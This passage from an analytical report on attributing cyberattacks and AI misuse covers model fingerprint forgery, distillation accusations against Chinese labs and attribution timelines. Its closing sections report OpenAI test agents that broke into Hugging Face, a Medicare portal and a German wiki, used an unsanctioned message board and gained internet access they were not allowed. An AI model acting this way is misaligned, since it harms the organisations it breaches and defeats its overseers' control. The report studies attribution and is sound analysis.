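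How hard a trace is to fake also depends on the suspect and changes over time. An intelligence agency can produce fakes that a criminal lacks the resources to make. Once Kaspersky had explained its check, later forgers knew that the header had to match the program. Investigators therefore do best with traces that their particular suspects would find hard to fake, and with traces from different sources, such as a hosting company's records and a victim's logs, because a forger who controls the malware doesn't necessarily control either.

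The opposite mistake is to dismiss true evidence as planted. Olympic Destroyer loaded pieces of a public demonstration of EternalBlue, an exploit NotPetya had used, but never ran them. Talos thought the author had probably left them as a trap for analysts, though they might also have been remnants of an abandoned feature. Yet the indictment charges Andrienko and Pliskin with writing parts of both NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer. If the charges are correct, the resemblance to NotPetya pointed to the right unit, even if the pieces were planted.

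The possibility that someone copied a clue is not enough reason to discard it, because any clue in malware could have been copied and every culprit could use that defence. A claim that a clue was planted needs its own evidence, ideally a contradiction like the one in the wiper. Evidence that another party had both the means and a reason to plant the clue is weaker but still useful. Until they have such evidence, analysts can test the clue and say nothing about the culprit, as Kaspersky did in February 2018. Waiting helps because, as Talos pointed out, a wrong public accusation gives the real attacker something to cite when denying responsibility.

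### Signs of origin on an AI release

Planted provenance means false signs of origin attached to an AI model or its release. The table ranks the usual signs from easiest to hardest to fake, although the first three are all so easy to fake that their order hardly matters.

| Sign of origin | What faking it takes | What might expose the fake |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and documentation | Copying or writing some text | Files that do not fit the description |
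| The model's statement about its maker | An instruction or a little fine-tuning | Different answers to differently worded questions |
| Licence text | Copying a file | Code or weights that come from elsewhere |
| Upload account | Opening a lookalike account, or taking over a real one | The platform's login records |
| Behaviour | Training on another model's outputs | A comparison of weights |
| Weights | Theft, unless the developer has published them | Records of who had access |
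| Hardware and staff records | Matching false records at several organisations, and silent employees | One supplier or employee who tells the truth |

The entry for weights needs care because a forger may not have to fake them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its refusals and publish the result under the original developer's name. The weights would match because the model really was derived from the developer's, just as the tools Turla used really were Iranian.

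Behaviour has a similar weakness, but some parts of it are harder to imitate than others. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned image generators towards new styles, measurements of an image's content and look followed the new style, but low-level forensic traces still followed the base model. Passing finished images through a component from a different model family also did not change the attribution for three newer families. However, the earlier tests with Stable Diffusion showed that replacing the decoder inside a generator could change the attribution completely. An output fingerprint may therefore survive changes to the finished files but fail when someone changes the model.

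### Why a model may name the wrong maker

A language model learns to continue text in likely ways and has no memory of who trained it. If its training data contain many conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself as another company's product, that introduction may become its most likely answer to "Who made you?" The developer may have added those conversations deliberately, by distilling the other company's model, or they may have come from web pages where people posted their chats, but in neither case has anyone planted false evidence.

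Developers can use fine-tuning or hidden instructions to correct a model's answer about who made it, but the correction may not hold in every language or for every wording of the question. The right answer can also be unclear. One of the small models that DeepSeek derived from Qwen or Llama might name DeepSeek, Alibaba or Meta, and that answer could be correct about part of the model's history.

A model's wrong answer about who made it is mainly a clue about its training text. It is compatible with distillation but can't establish it while scraped conversations remain a plausible explanation. An investigator could ask the question many times in several languages, with and without the developer's instructions where possible. If the answers vary, leftover training text is more likely. A single fixed answer suggests that somebody chose it, though that could be the real maker or an impostor.

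A model's self-identification is somewhat stronger evidence when it goes against the developer's wishes, as when Pony Alpha identified itself as GLM before Zhipu had claimed it. But a forger can stage such a slip as easily as any other answer, so it is mainly useful for choosing which model to compare first.

### False claims of ownership

The accuser may be the one who forges a fingerprint match. A company could claim that a rival copied its model when the rival's model was trained independently. If the test relies on questions and answers, the accuser writes the questions, and those tuned to produce a particular response from one model sometimes produce it from unrelated models too. The accuser can then present the matching responses as proof of copying. Zhang and colleagues describe this weakness in behavioural fingerprints. Shao and colleagues propose requiring the questions to draw out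 a specific answer chosen in advance, which Zhang and colleagues judge makes a false claim harder but still possible.

An accuser who supplies the input can manipulate even a test that examines a model's internal structure. Zhang and colleagues found that a dishonest accuser could tune the input to one such test, HuRef, until unrelated models seemed similar. Their own method, SELF, uses only the weights, so the accuser has no input to tune. But it assumes that a trusted examiner gets temporary access to both models, and a company may refuse that access.

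Behavioural tests would be more reliable if the accuser deposited its questions with a neutral party before the suspect model appeared. The neutral party could also put the questions to a range of models with no connection to either company, since questions deposited early could still have been tuned on other public models. If the unconnected models matched as well, the claim would fail.

SELF also offers a mathematical reason to think that tampering has a price. The singular values in its fingerprint measure stretching, and a standard result, Weyl's inequality, limits how far they can move:

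change in any singular value ≤ largest stretch produced by the change to the matrix

A copier who wants to shift a singular value by a given amount must alter the matrix by at least that much, and large alterations risk damaging the model. The same limit applies to a forger who wants to move an unrelated model's singular values towards a rival's. Further training might repair some of the damage, so the limit doesn't guarantee protection. SELF also uses eigenvalues, which have no such uniform limit, so a small change to some matrices can shift their eigenvalues a lot.

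Even a perfect match does not show who copied whom, because SELF's distance between two models is the same in either direction. If a thief steals an unreleased model and publishes it first, the real developer will look like the copier when it releases its own version.

### Who gains from framing a developer

A competitor could gain customers if regulators or the public believed that a rival had released a dangerous model. A government might want a pretext for restricting another country's AI companies, or cover for its own project. Whoever released the model has the simplest motive, to send investigators elsewhere. These motives don't identify the forger, because many parties may benefit from a false accusation they had no part in. North Korea's enemies gained from suspicion of Lazarus in 2018, and most of them had no part in the attack.

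The evidence an accused developer could offer depends on where the suspect model came from. If it does not descend from any of the developer's models, the developer could let an independent examiner compare the weights. This would answer a claim about particular models, but an accuser could always allege that another, secret one exists. If the suspect model descends from weights the developer published, the publication date shows that many others could have modified them. If it descends from unpublished weights, access logs might reveal a theft, but the developer would then have to admit to poor security to deny the release.

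Records of the training run are the best defence against a thief who claims to be the original author. Developers usually save copies of the weights throughout training, as well as logs and the order of the training data. Someone who stole only the finished weights would lack this history, and forging a convincing one that ends in the same weights should be far harder than copying a file. If the thief took these records too, the developer would need evidence from outside its own systems, such as a cloud provider's bills from before the theft.

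A digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, would help show where a model came from and guard against impersonation. If a company signed all its official releases, users could reject an unsigned model that carried its name. But a missing signature would be weak evidence that the company wasn't the source, because a company that wanted to release a model secretly would leave it unsigned.

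## Evidence held by companies and who can check it

Companies hold most of the records that could clear or incriminate an accused AI developer. They also hold most of the evidence of cyber intrusions, because it is on the victim's computers and the victim often hires a security company to examine them. A security company with hundreds of clients can follow one hacking group across many victims, which no single victim can do.

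Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017) add in *Stateless Attribution*, a study from the US research organisation RAND, that some antivirus companies collect data even about harmless files on their customers' machines. A global security company may therefore know more about an intrusion than a government with weak intelligence services. This helps explain why companies often name a culprit first. In June 2016 CrowdStrike blamed Russian state actors for the intrusion at the Democratic National Committee, months before the US government did.

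An AI company that sells access to its models can observe an intrusion even more closely, because its logs may contain the intruder's instructions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage operation that used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to rewrite it until they no longer did. The victims would have seen only the finished malware.

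### What Mandiant published about APT1

Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) is the model for accusations made by companies. Three years earlier, Mandiant had said there was no way to determine how far the Chinese government was involved in cyber espionage of this kind. It changed its assessment after tracing one group's intrusions at 141 organisations in 20 industries.

Over two years, Mandiant recorded the group's operators logging in to their own attack servers 1,905 times. In 97% of these sessions the operator's keyboard was set to simplified Chinese. The logins came from 832 internet addresses, 817 of them in China. The operators also used a relay tool, HTRAN, from 614 addresses, all but one of them in four blocks registered in Shanghai. Mandiant traced the group to four networks, two of which served Pudong, the district where Unit 61398 of the Chinese army is based.

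Mandiant had to infer the link from Pudong to the army, since several million people live in the district. It supported the inference by comparing the unit with the group. Both were large, the unit required its staff to know English and computer network operations, and 87% of the victims had their headquarters in English-speaking countries. China Telecom had also installed special fibre-optic lines for the unit in the name of national defence. The only alternative Mandiant could see was that a secret, well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers had spent years doing the same job "right outside of Unit 61398's gates". Mandiant thought this unlikely, but stating it let readers judge how much the evidence had to rule out.

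Mandiant released more than 3,000 indicators, which are traces such as domain names, internet addresses and malware signatures. Any company could search its own network for these traces of APT1, and any researcher could look up the domains. Mandiant also published 13 encryption certificates, descriptions of over 40 families of malware and videos of the attackers at work. It used no classified information. However, nobody outside Mandiant could check its count of 1,905 logins, and Mandiant did not name the victims.

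### Anthropic's accusation against three Chinese labs

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of secretly distilling its model, Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service. This is the closest existing precedent for attributing a dangerous AI project, because Anthropic used ordinary cyber methods to trace a way of developing AI to specific companies.

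| Lab | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic | How Anthropic says it made the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive replies | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
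| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for nearly 80% of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%, although DeepSeek is the best known of the three.

The labs allegedly bought access from commercial proxy services, which spread requests over many accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic closed. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. An internet address may therefore lead only to the proxy, much as the trail in Lin's example led first to Karen's computer. To trace requests past the proxy, Anthropic needed clues that passed through it with the request. It calls these "request metadata" but doesn't specify what they were. It also says some industry partners saw the same actors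 on their own platforms, and it has high confidence in the attribution to each lab.

Anthropic published its totals, a description of its methods and one sample prompt, which approximates prompts it had seen. It released no internet addresses, account records or original prompts, and discussed no alternative explanation. Most of what it published describes evidence that readers can't see, although Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". Readers have to trust Anthropic's account of what the metadata contained, how it separated the labs' requests from other customers', and what the unnamed partners observed.

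Anthropic also sent technical indicators to other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities, so these partners can check more than the public can. Their observations could be particularly valuable if they came from their own logs, but less so if they went looking for a suspect that Anthropic had already named.

### From requests to training

The accusation includes the claims that employees of the three labs controlled the accounts, that they wanted Claude's answers as training data, and that their models learned from those answers. Anthropic's logs are direct evidence only for the first claim, and the proxies make it harder to tell from the logs who controlled the accounts.

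For the second claim, Anthropic relies on the pattern of requests. A single prompt asking for careful data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts do not look like ordinary work. Some of the DeepSeek prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed. Such written reasoning is much more useful for training a model than for getting a task done.

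The case against MiniMax is less clear than the 13 million exchanges suggest. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. That fits a centrally run campaign, but ordinary programmers also switch quickly to better models. US agencies later reported that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. Some of the exchanges could therefore have come from engineers writing software. That would still have broken Anthropic's rules, but it would not have been distillation. Anthropic may well be able to tell the two apart, but it has not published the figures that would show how.

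The labs' records of what they trained on are the best evidence for the third claim. Comparing weights cannot reveal distillation, and Anthropic has not released Claude's weights anyway.

### NSTM-4 and what followed

Other American developers made similar accusations that February. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google reported an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

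On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent the heads of federal departments and agencies a memorandum on the subject, NSTM-4 (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*). The office's director, Michael Kratsios, blamed industrial-scale campaigns on foreign entities "principally based in China". The Next Web reported that the memorandum committed the government to sharing intelligence with American AI companies and exploring ways to hold the perpetrators accountable. Commentators in Lawfare doubted this would frighten the Chinese labs.

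The day before the memorandum, a House committee had advanced a stronger measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require assessments of such extraction, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. If a company's reading of its own logs could lead to sanctions against a competitor, the evidence would need to be much better than it has to be for a blog post.

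In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest distillation attack it had seen. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US federal cybersecurity agency) issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) of running such campaigns, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Even if the agencies are right, government awareness falls well short of what would make a state legally responsible.

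In their accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the American models that each company distilled and the skills it wanted, but don't explain how they linked the requests to the company. The DeepSeek list appears to contain a mistake. It covers models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, yet it includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 came out in January 2025, but DeepSeek updated both of its models later, so the agencies may simply have given the wrong end date. The mistake doesn't disprove the claim that DeepSeek distilled American models. Readers can find it by checking release dates, but they have no similar way to test the claims about accounts and proxies.

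Two days after the advisory, Anthropic attributed campaigns since February to seven Chinese labs. According to CyberScoop, the labs included Xiaomi, which the agencies had not named. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

These accusations may be less independent than they appear. The agencies allege that Moonshot took data from Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's September report mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models. If the agencies learned of that case from Anthropic, both statements rest on the same logs. OpenAI's accusation would add more evidence if it is based on OpenAI's own records.

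### Replies and objections

Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, written for the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment at the time. They quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" from competitors and that the whole industry uses distillation.

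China's foreign ministry called the claims in the September advisory unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Its commerce ministry called them groundless and without legal basis (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). The commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral, common technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

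The ministry is right that distillation is common, and both Anthropic and the US agencies accept that it can be legitimate. They object to using false accounts and evading restrictions, which the ministry's reply, as Xinhua reported it, did not address. The reply therefore disputes how serious the act was more than who did it. That is still a real question. The day after Anthropic's first accusation, Fortune (2026) asked where illicit distillation ends and standard industry practice begins.

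The US agencies describe distillation as the "critical core" of the six companies' development, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure its role in China's wider AI sector. Counts of exchanges also do not show how good the companies' models would have been without the distilled data. Finding that out would require training comparable models with and without it.

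### Why outsiders struggle to check

Security companies have interests of their own. Davis and colleagues observe that dramatic reports attract clients, which rewards companies for publishing quickly, and that rivals have reason to reject the findings. Companies can also have ties to governments. The CIA's investment fund helped finance FireEye, which later bought Mandiant, and FireEye's chief executive expressed reservations about publicising US-backed attacks. Press reports have accused Kaspersky of overlooking suspected Russian attacks. A company's choice of clients also affects which intrusions it sees.

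Anthropic was less independent than Mandiant because it was the victim, the investigator and a competitor of the accused. It also supports limits on selling advanced chips to China. In its February post, it argued that the labs' rapid progress did not show that those limits had failed, because the progress depended in significant part on capabilities taken from American models. These interests don't make the accusation false, and inventing the data would have been risky because Anthropic was sharing indicators with companies and authorities that could compare them with their own. A more likely problem is that Anthropic counted ambiguous traffic as distillation, with no neutral party there to object.

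The logs contain other people's data, which complicates publishing them. A proxy's unrelated customers may have sent Claude business plans or medical questions, and payment details and account names could identify these customers even if the prompts were removed.

Publishing evidence also helps the accused hide next time. Mandiant warned that some indicators lose their value soon after release, and it expected Unit 61398 to change its techniques. An AI company may be able to reveal the names of closed accounts safely enough, but its methods for recognising a campaign are more sensitive. A lab that knew which patterns exposed it could vary its prompts and timing. According to the US agencies, Chinese companies already switch routes automatically when an AI company blocks them, and test the answers they receive for signs of countermeasures.

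### Proposals for an independent body

Davis and colleagues looked at well-known cyberattacks from 1986 to 2017 and found no standard method for assessing evidence and no common measure of confidence. They distinguish finding the culprit from convincing an audience. A government that has identified the culprit may still fail to convince people who distrust it if it withholds its evidence.

The researchers propose a permanent international consortium of companies and other non-state experts. It would investigate major attacks, attribute them as precisely as the evidence allowed, and publish both the evidence and the finding, but it would not punish anyone. They want it to be permanent so that investigators can build a shared database over many years. As a partial precedent, they cite Operation Blockbuster, in which several companies led by Novetta jointly connected the Sony Pictures attack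 to the Lazarus group.

Under the proposal, states would have no formal seat. The Internet Governance Project agreed in its review, and compared the argument for excluding states to the argument for keeping them from running the internet. It also quoted the study's call for members from "across geopolitical lines" to reduce political influence on the findings.

Davis and colleagues acknowledge that without states, the consortium would lack intercepted messages and informants, and so would fail to reach a conclusion in some cases. These might be the cases that matter most. The proposal also shifts the conflict of interest from states to security companies, which would be judging incidents from which they earn money. Microsoft, which publishes attributions itself and sells software that attackers break into, paid for the study. Davis and colleagues say little about who would fund the consortium.

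A consortium of companies and academics would also have difficulty getting access. The study uses the International Atomic Energy Agency as one model, but nuclear inspectors enter sites under agreements that governments have signed, whereas the consortium could only request access. It would also have to persuade Chinese and Russian experts to join, even though it would often be asked to judge their governments.

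More modest reforms would keep the same investigators but standardise their work. Stimson Center's *Whodunit in Cyberspace* describes calls for agreed levels of transparency and standards for handling evidence, and Kaspersky has argued for making technical attribution more transparent and accessible. Common standards would make different companies' reports easier to compare but would not give outsiders access to the logs.

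### What an AI version would need

An independent body could be more useful for investigating distillation than for investigating many intrusions, because companies hold most of the evidence on distillation. The body would need confidential access to their logs. When a company detected a campaign, it could preserve the records and give the body a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the records that would change if anyone altered them. Examiners could later work on the records inside the company's secure system, without taking copies. They could use the hash to confirm that nobody had edited the records since the company deposited it, but not that the records were complete or genuine to begin with. Examiners should therefore also ask cloud providers and payment companies for corresponding records.

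The examiners should choose some of the accounts themselves, including ones the company never flagged. Otherwise they would see only the traffic that fits the accusation. They could also test how often the company's method wrongly links accounts to the accused lab. If they ran it on 300 accounts belonging to businesses with no connection to the lab and found no false links, its error rate would probably be below 1%, by the 3/n rule. That limit is too weak for a company that screens a million innocent accounts, because a 1% error rate would wrongly implicate 10,000 of them. To show that the number was probably below 100, the examiners would need 30,000 test accounts without an error. A large AI company has enough customers for such a test, but researchers who test model fingerprints struggle to find that many unrelated models.

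The body should publish its method before it takes a case. In each case, it should give separate confidence levels for who controlled the accounts, whether the accounts were collecting training data, whether a model learned from that data, and whether a government knew. A single "high confidence" rating for the whole accusation would hide which of these findings are weaker. Examiners from competing AI companies should not judge the case, though those companies could supply logs.

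One of the US agencies' recommendations might help establish whether a suspect model was trained on a company's answers. The agencies advise AI companies that suspect distillation to alter their models' answers subtly, making them less useful. If a company deposited some distinctive altered answers with the body in advance, examiners could later check whether the suspect model reproduced them more often than unrelated models did. A match would be strong evidence of training on those answers, provided they had not leaked onto the public web. The company would have to make only harmless changes, because some of the suspected users will be ordinary customers.

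The accused lab needs a right of reply before publication, with the specific allegations, enough account details to investigate them, and a fixed time to respond. It might show that a proxy had misused its name, that the employee concerned had left, or that its engineers were only writing software. It could also let the examiners inspect its training records under the same seal. A guilty lab could use the notice to change its methods and delete its own files, but it could not delete the logs that the accuser has already preserved.

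A lab might refuse to take part, perhaps because it distrusts the body or its government forbids it. The examiners should report the refusal but not treat it as evidence of guilt, since an innocent company might keep outsiders away from its training data for the same reasons.

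## How long attribution takes

An independent review would lengthen a process that is often already slow. The UK and EU, for example, took 196 days to blame Centre 16 for the attack on Poland's energy sector. Before anyone can publicly name an intruder, someone has to discover the intrusion, and investigators have to privately judge who was responsible. A government or company then decides when to publish that judgement.

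How long discovery takes depends mainly on how visible the act is. Sony Pictures' employees saw a threatening message on their screens on 24 November 2014, so the company knew about the attack at once. Spies, by contrast, try to stay hidden. SolarWinds customers could install the tampered updates from 26 March 2020, but the security company FireEye did not expose the operation until 13 December, 262 days later.

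### Intervals in eleven cases

The times in the table run from the day the damage or unauthorised access began to the day of the formal accusation or admission. In some cases officials had pointed to a suspect earlier. Ukraine's security service, for instance, blamed Russia for NotPetya within days.

| Case | Act began | Formal accusation or admission | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance theft | 29 October 2026 | 31 October 2026, FBI | 2 |
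| Bybit theft | 21 February 2025 | 26 February 2025, FBI | 5 |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11 July 2026 | 21 July 2026, OpenAI | 10 |
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | 19 December 2014, FBI | 25 |
| Viasat satellite network | 24 February 2022 | 10 May 2022, EU, UK, US and others | 75 |
| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | 24 September 2026, Australian government | 97 |
| Polish energy sector | 29 December 2025 | 13 July 2026, UK and EU | 196 |
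| DMM Bitcoin theft | 31 May 2024 | 23 December 2024, US and Japanese agencies | 206 |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 15 February 2018, UK, US and others | 233 |
| SolarWinds | 26 March 2020 | 15 April 2021, US and UK | 385 |
| Olympic Destroyer | 9 February 2018 | 19 October 2020, US and UK | 983 |

Leaks sometimes reveal when a government privately reached its conclusion. The *Washington Post* reported on 24 March 2022 that US intelligence analysts had concluded that Russian military hackers were behind the attack on Viasat, whose modems served Ukraine. The private judgement therefore took at most 28 days, and at least 47 more days passed before the public statement. For NotPetya, the same newspaper reported that the CIA had reached its conclusion in November 2017. The judgement therefore came 127 to 156 days after the attack, and the public accusation came 77 to 106 days after the judgement.

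Governments seldom explain the second wait. Some of it is diplomacy, since allies have to see the evidence and agree on a text, but analysts may also use the time to check their work. The SolarWinds case probably involved both. On 5 January 2021, 23 days after FireEye's disclosure, US agencies called the operation likely Russian in origin. They took another 100 days to name the SVR. During that time, a new president took office and his administration prepared the sanctions it announced with the accusation. But the second statement also named an agency and not just a country, which may have required more analysis.

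The United States was quick to accuse North Korea of the Sony attack partly because it had already been spying on the country. *The New York Times* reported in January 2015 that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks for years before the attack.

The FBI blamed all three cryptocurrency thefts on the same North Korean group, TraderTraitor, which makes them useful to compare. The FBI (2024), Japan's police and a US Defense Department cybercrime centre jointly named the group as responsible for the DMM Bitcoin theft. By then investigators had traced the operation back to March 2024. Particle.news' *North Korean Hackers Linked to $308M Theft from Japanese Crypto Exchange* reports that one of the hackers posed as a recruiter on LinkedIn that month. After the Binance theft, the FBI accused the group in two days and published far less about how it had broken in.

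The FBI had reason to hurry because the hackers were already moving the $6.3 billion through thousands of apparently automated transactions (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), and it wanted exchanges to block the addresses involved. Evidence was also available quickly. Ari Redbord of the analysis firm TRM Labs said investigators can trace such funds in real time (ABC News, 2026, *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack*).

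Eleven well-known cases cannot establish a typical delay. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Paulus, 2023) compares a larger set of 164 official attributions, of which 109 are American, 32 German, 17 Australian and 6 Japanese. Many of these statements include when the operation took place, so a researcher could calculate the total delay in those cases. Separating the forensic delay from the political delay would be much harder, because governments rarely disclose when they reached their private judgement.

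Any collection of accusations also omits the intrusions that nobody has attributed. Suppose governments eventually attribute half of all serious intrusions, and half of those within 100 days. The median delay in the published cases would be 100 days, but an intruder would have only a 25% chance of being named within that time.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion at Hugging Face is unusually well documented because both the victim and the company responsible published timelines. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July 2026, according to its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The earliest actions took place on other organisations' systems. The break-in at Hugging Face itself lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July.

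Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system, apparently built on a tool for security research. The company could infer this from how the intruder worked, with thousands of actions spread over many short-lived computing environments. It did not know which model was involved, and suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. As with Hunter Alpha, the initial list of suspects did not include the right answer. The models were OpenAI's own, which OpenAI was running internally with their safeguards deliberately reduced for a test.

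Hugging Face also had a clue to the motive. Co-founder Thomas Wolf told *The Wall Street Journal* that the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets, not looking for anything a human attacker could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The only customer content it accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to tests of AI hacking skills. This made an ordinary thief less likely, but it didn't identify the intruder, because many companies and researchers use such tests.

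Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server. The name alone was ambiguous at the time, because an outside attacker might have broken into OpenAI first or planted the name. OpenAI itself first worried that it was a victim. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected its data.

According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July about unusual activity in the company's research systems. Staff traced the activity to a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym, but nothing yet connected it to Hugging Face. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because an intruder had taken them, and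 it had also come across the same outside account. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that the two incidents were probably connected, and publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

An admission should be checked like any other evidence. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warned that such disclosures also advertise a powerful model, and advised scepticism until someone independent corroborated OpenAI's account. The stolen credentials largely answer this objection. Hugging Face had not published them, so OpenAI's possession of the same ones was like a confession containing details only the culprit would know. The companies' first accounts differed on how the intruder got in, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* observed, but OpenAI's later report described the route that Hugging Face had found.

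According to CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI realised it was responsible only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. OpenAI's own dates also put the realisation after the post, but they don't show that OpenAI needed the post to find out, since the credentials would have led it to contact Hugging Face anyway.

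OpenAI could have been much quicker. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and gaining internet access they were not supposed to have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that an alert on 27 June led responders to the message board, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. These warnings came before the break-in, so nobody could have used them to attribute it. But if staff had followed them up, they might have prevented the break-in, or at least recognised their own agents in Hugging Face's description.

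Identifying the models took longer than identifying the company. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later it explained that the pre-release model was a research prototype never meant for release. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had meanwhile told *Fortune* that the company had mentioned only two of the models. According to the August report, which describes two models, the prototype did most of the work.

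Attribution therefore took ten days even though the culprit investigated itself and came forward. A hostile operator could have read the 16 July post and started deleting logs. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The server name or the outside account might eventually have led investigators to OpenAI, but probably not within the next five days.

### When only the culprit knows

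In Australia's Medicare case, the victim did not notice the breach and learned of it from OpenAI almost three months later. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal on 19 June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, gives the dates of the later steps. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of agent activity. On 10 September it emailed an address that the agency responsible for Medicare used for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister announced the breach on 24 September.

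Of the 97 days, 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, another 29 before it told the agency, and a further 14 before the public heard. Attribution took no separate effort, because the records that revealed the breach also showed whose agent was responsible. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised both the time OpenAI took and its use of a general mailbox. The government was partly responsible for the last two weeks of delay. The tabled messages show officials worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

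A culprit can also privately conclude that it was responsible and not disclose it. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed only after a Reuters report that its agents had hijacked a German wiki. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. Without that leak, people outside the company might never have learned of the incident.

### What delay costs in AI

Attribution doesn't need to be fast if its purpose is to punish an act that is already over. The US charged the alleged creators of Olympic Destroyer 983 days after the attack, and France took ten years to formally blame the GRU for sabotaging TV5Monde. Both accusations came far too late to help the victims, but they could still discourage future attacks.

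A response meant to stop a training run has a deadline. DeepSeek reported that the main phase of training for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips. That gives the length of the run:

2,664,000 ÷ 2,048 ÷ 24 ≈ 54 days

Only four of the eleven cases took less time than this, and in each, investigators had an advantage they might not have against an unknown developer running a covert project. In the Binance and Bybit thefts, they already knew the group and could trace the money. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI came forward. Before the Sony attack, the NSA had reportedly been inside North Korean networks. A fine-tune can also finish in days or hours, which is less time than even the FBI's response to the Binance theft took.

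The time left in a run when it is discovered matters more than the run's total length, because investigators are unlikely to discover it on the first day. Suppose a run lasts 90 days and an intelligence agency discovers it on day 30. If the agency takes 28 days to reach a private judgement, as US analysts did for Viasat, it does so on day 58, with 32 days left. If its government then waits 47 days to make a joint accusation, the accusation comes on day 105, which is 15 days after the run has finished.

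A government that wants to stop a run would therefore usually have to act on its private judgement, for example by quietly confronting the developer or the state that hosts it. It could prepare a public accusation at the same time. Even if faster diplomacy halved the 47 days in this example, the accusation would have only about a week to have any effect.

Even attribution by the end of a training run may come too late. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" experimental model on 11 June. If this was the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, as the timeline suggests, the break-in began only 30 days after training did. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July, two weeks after the break-in began.

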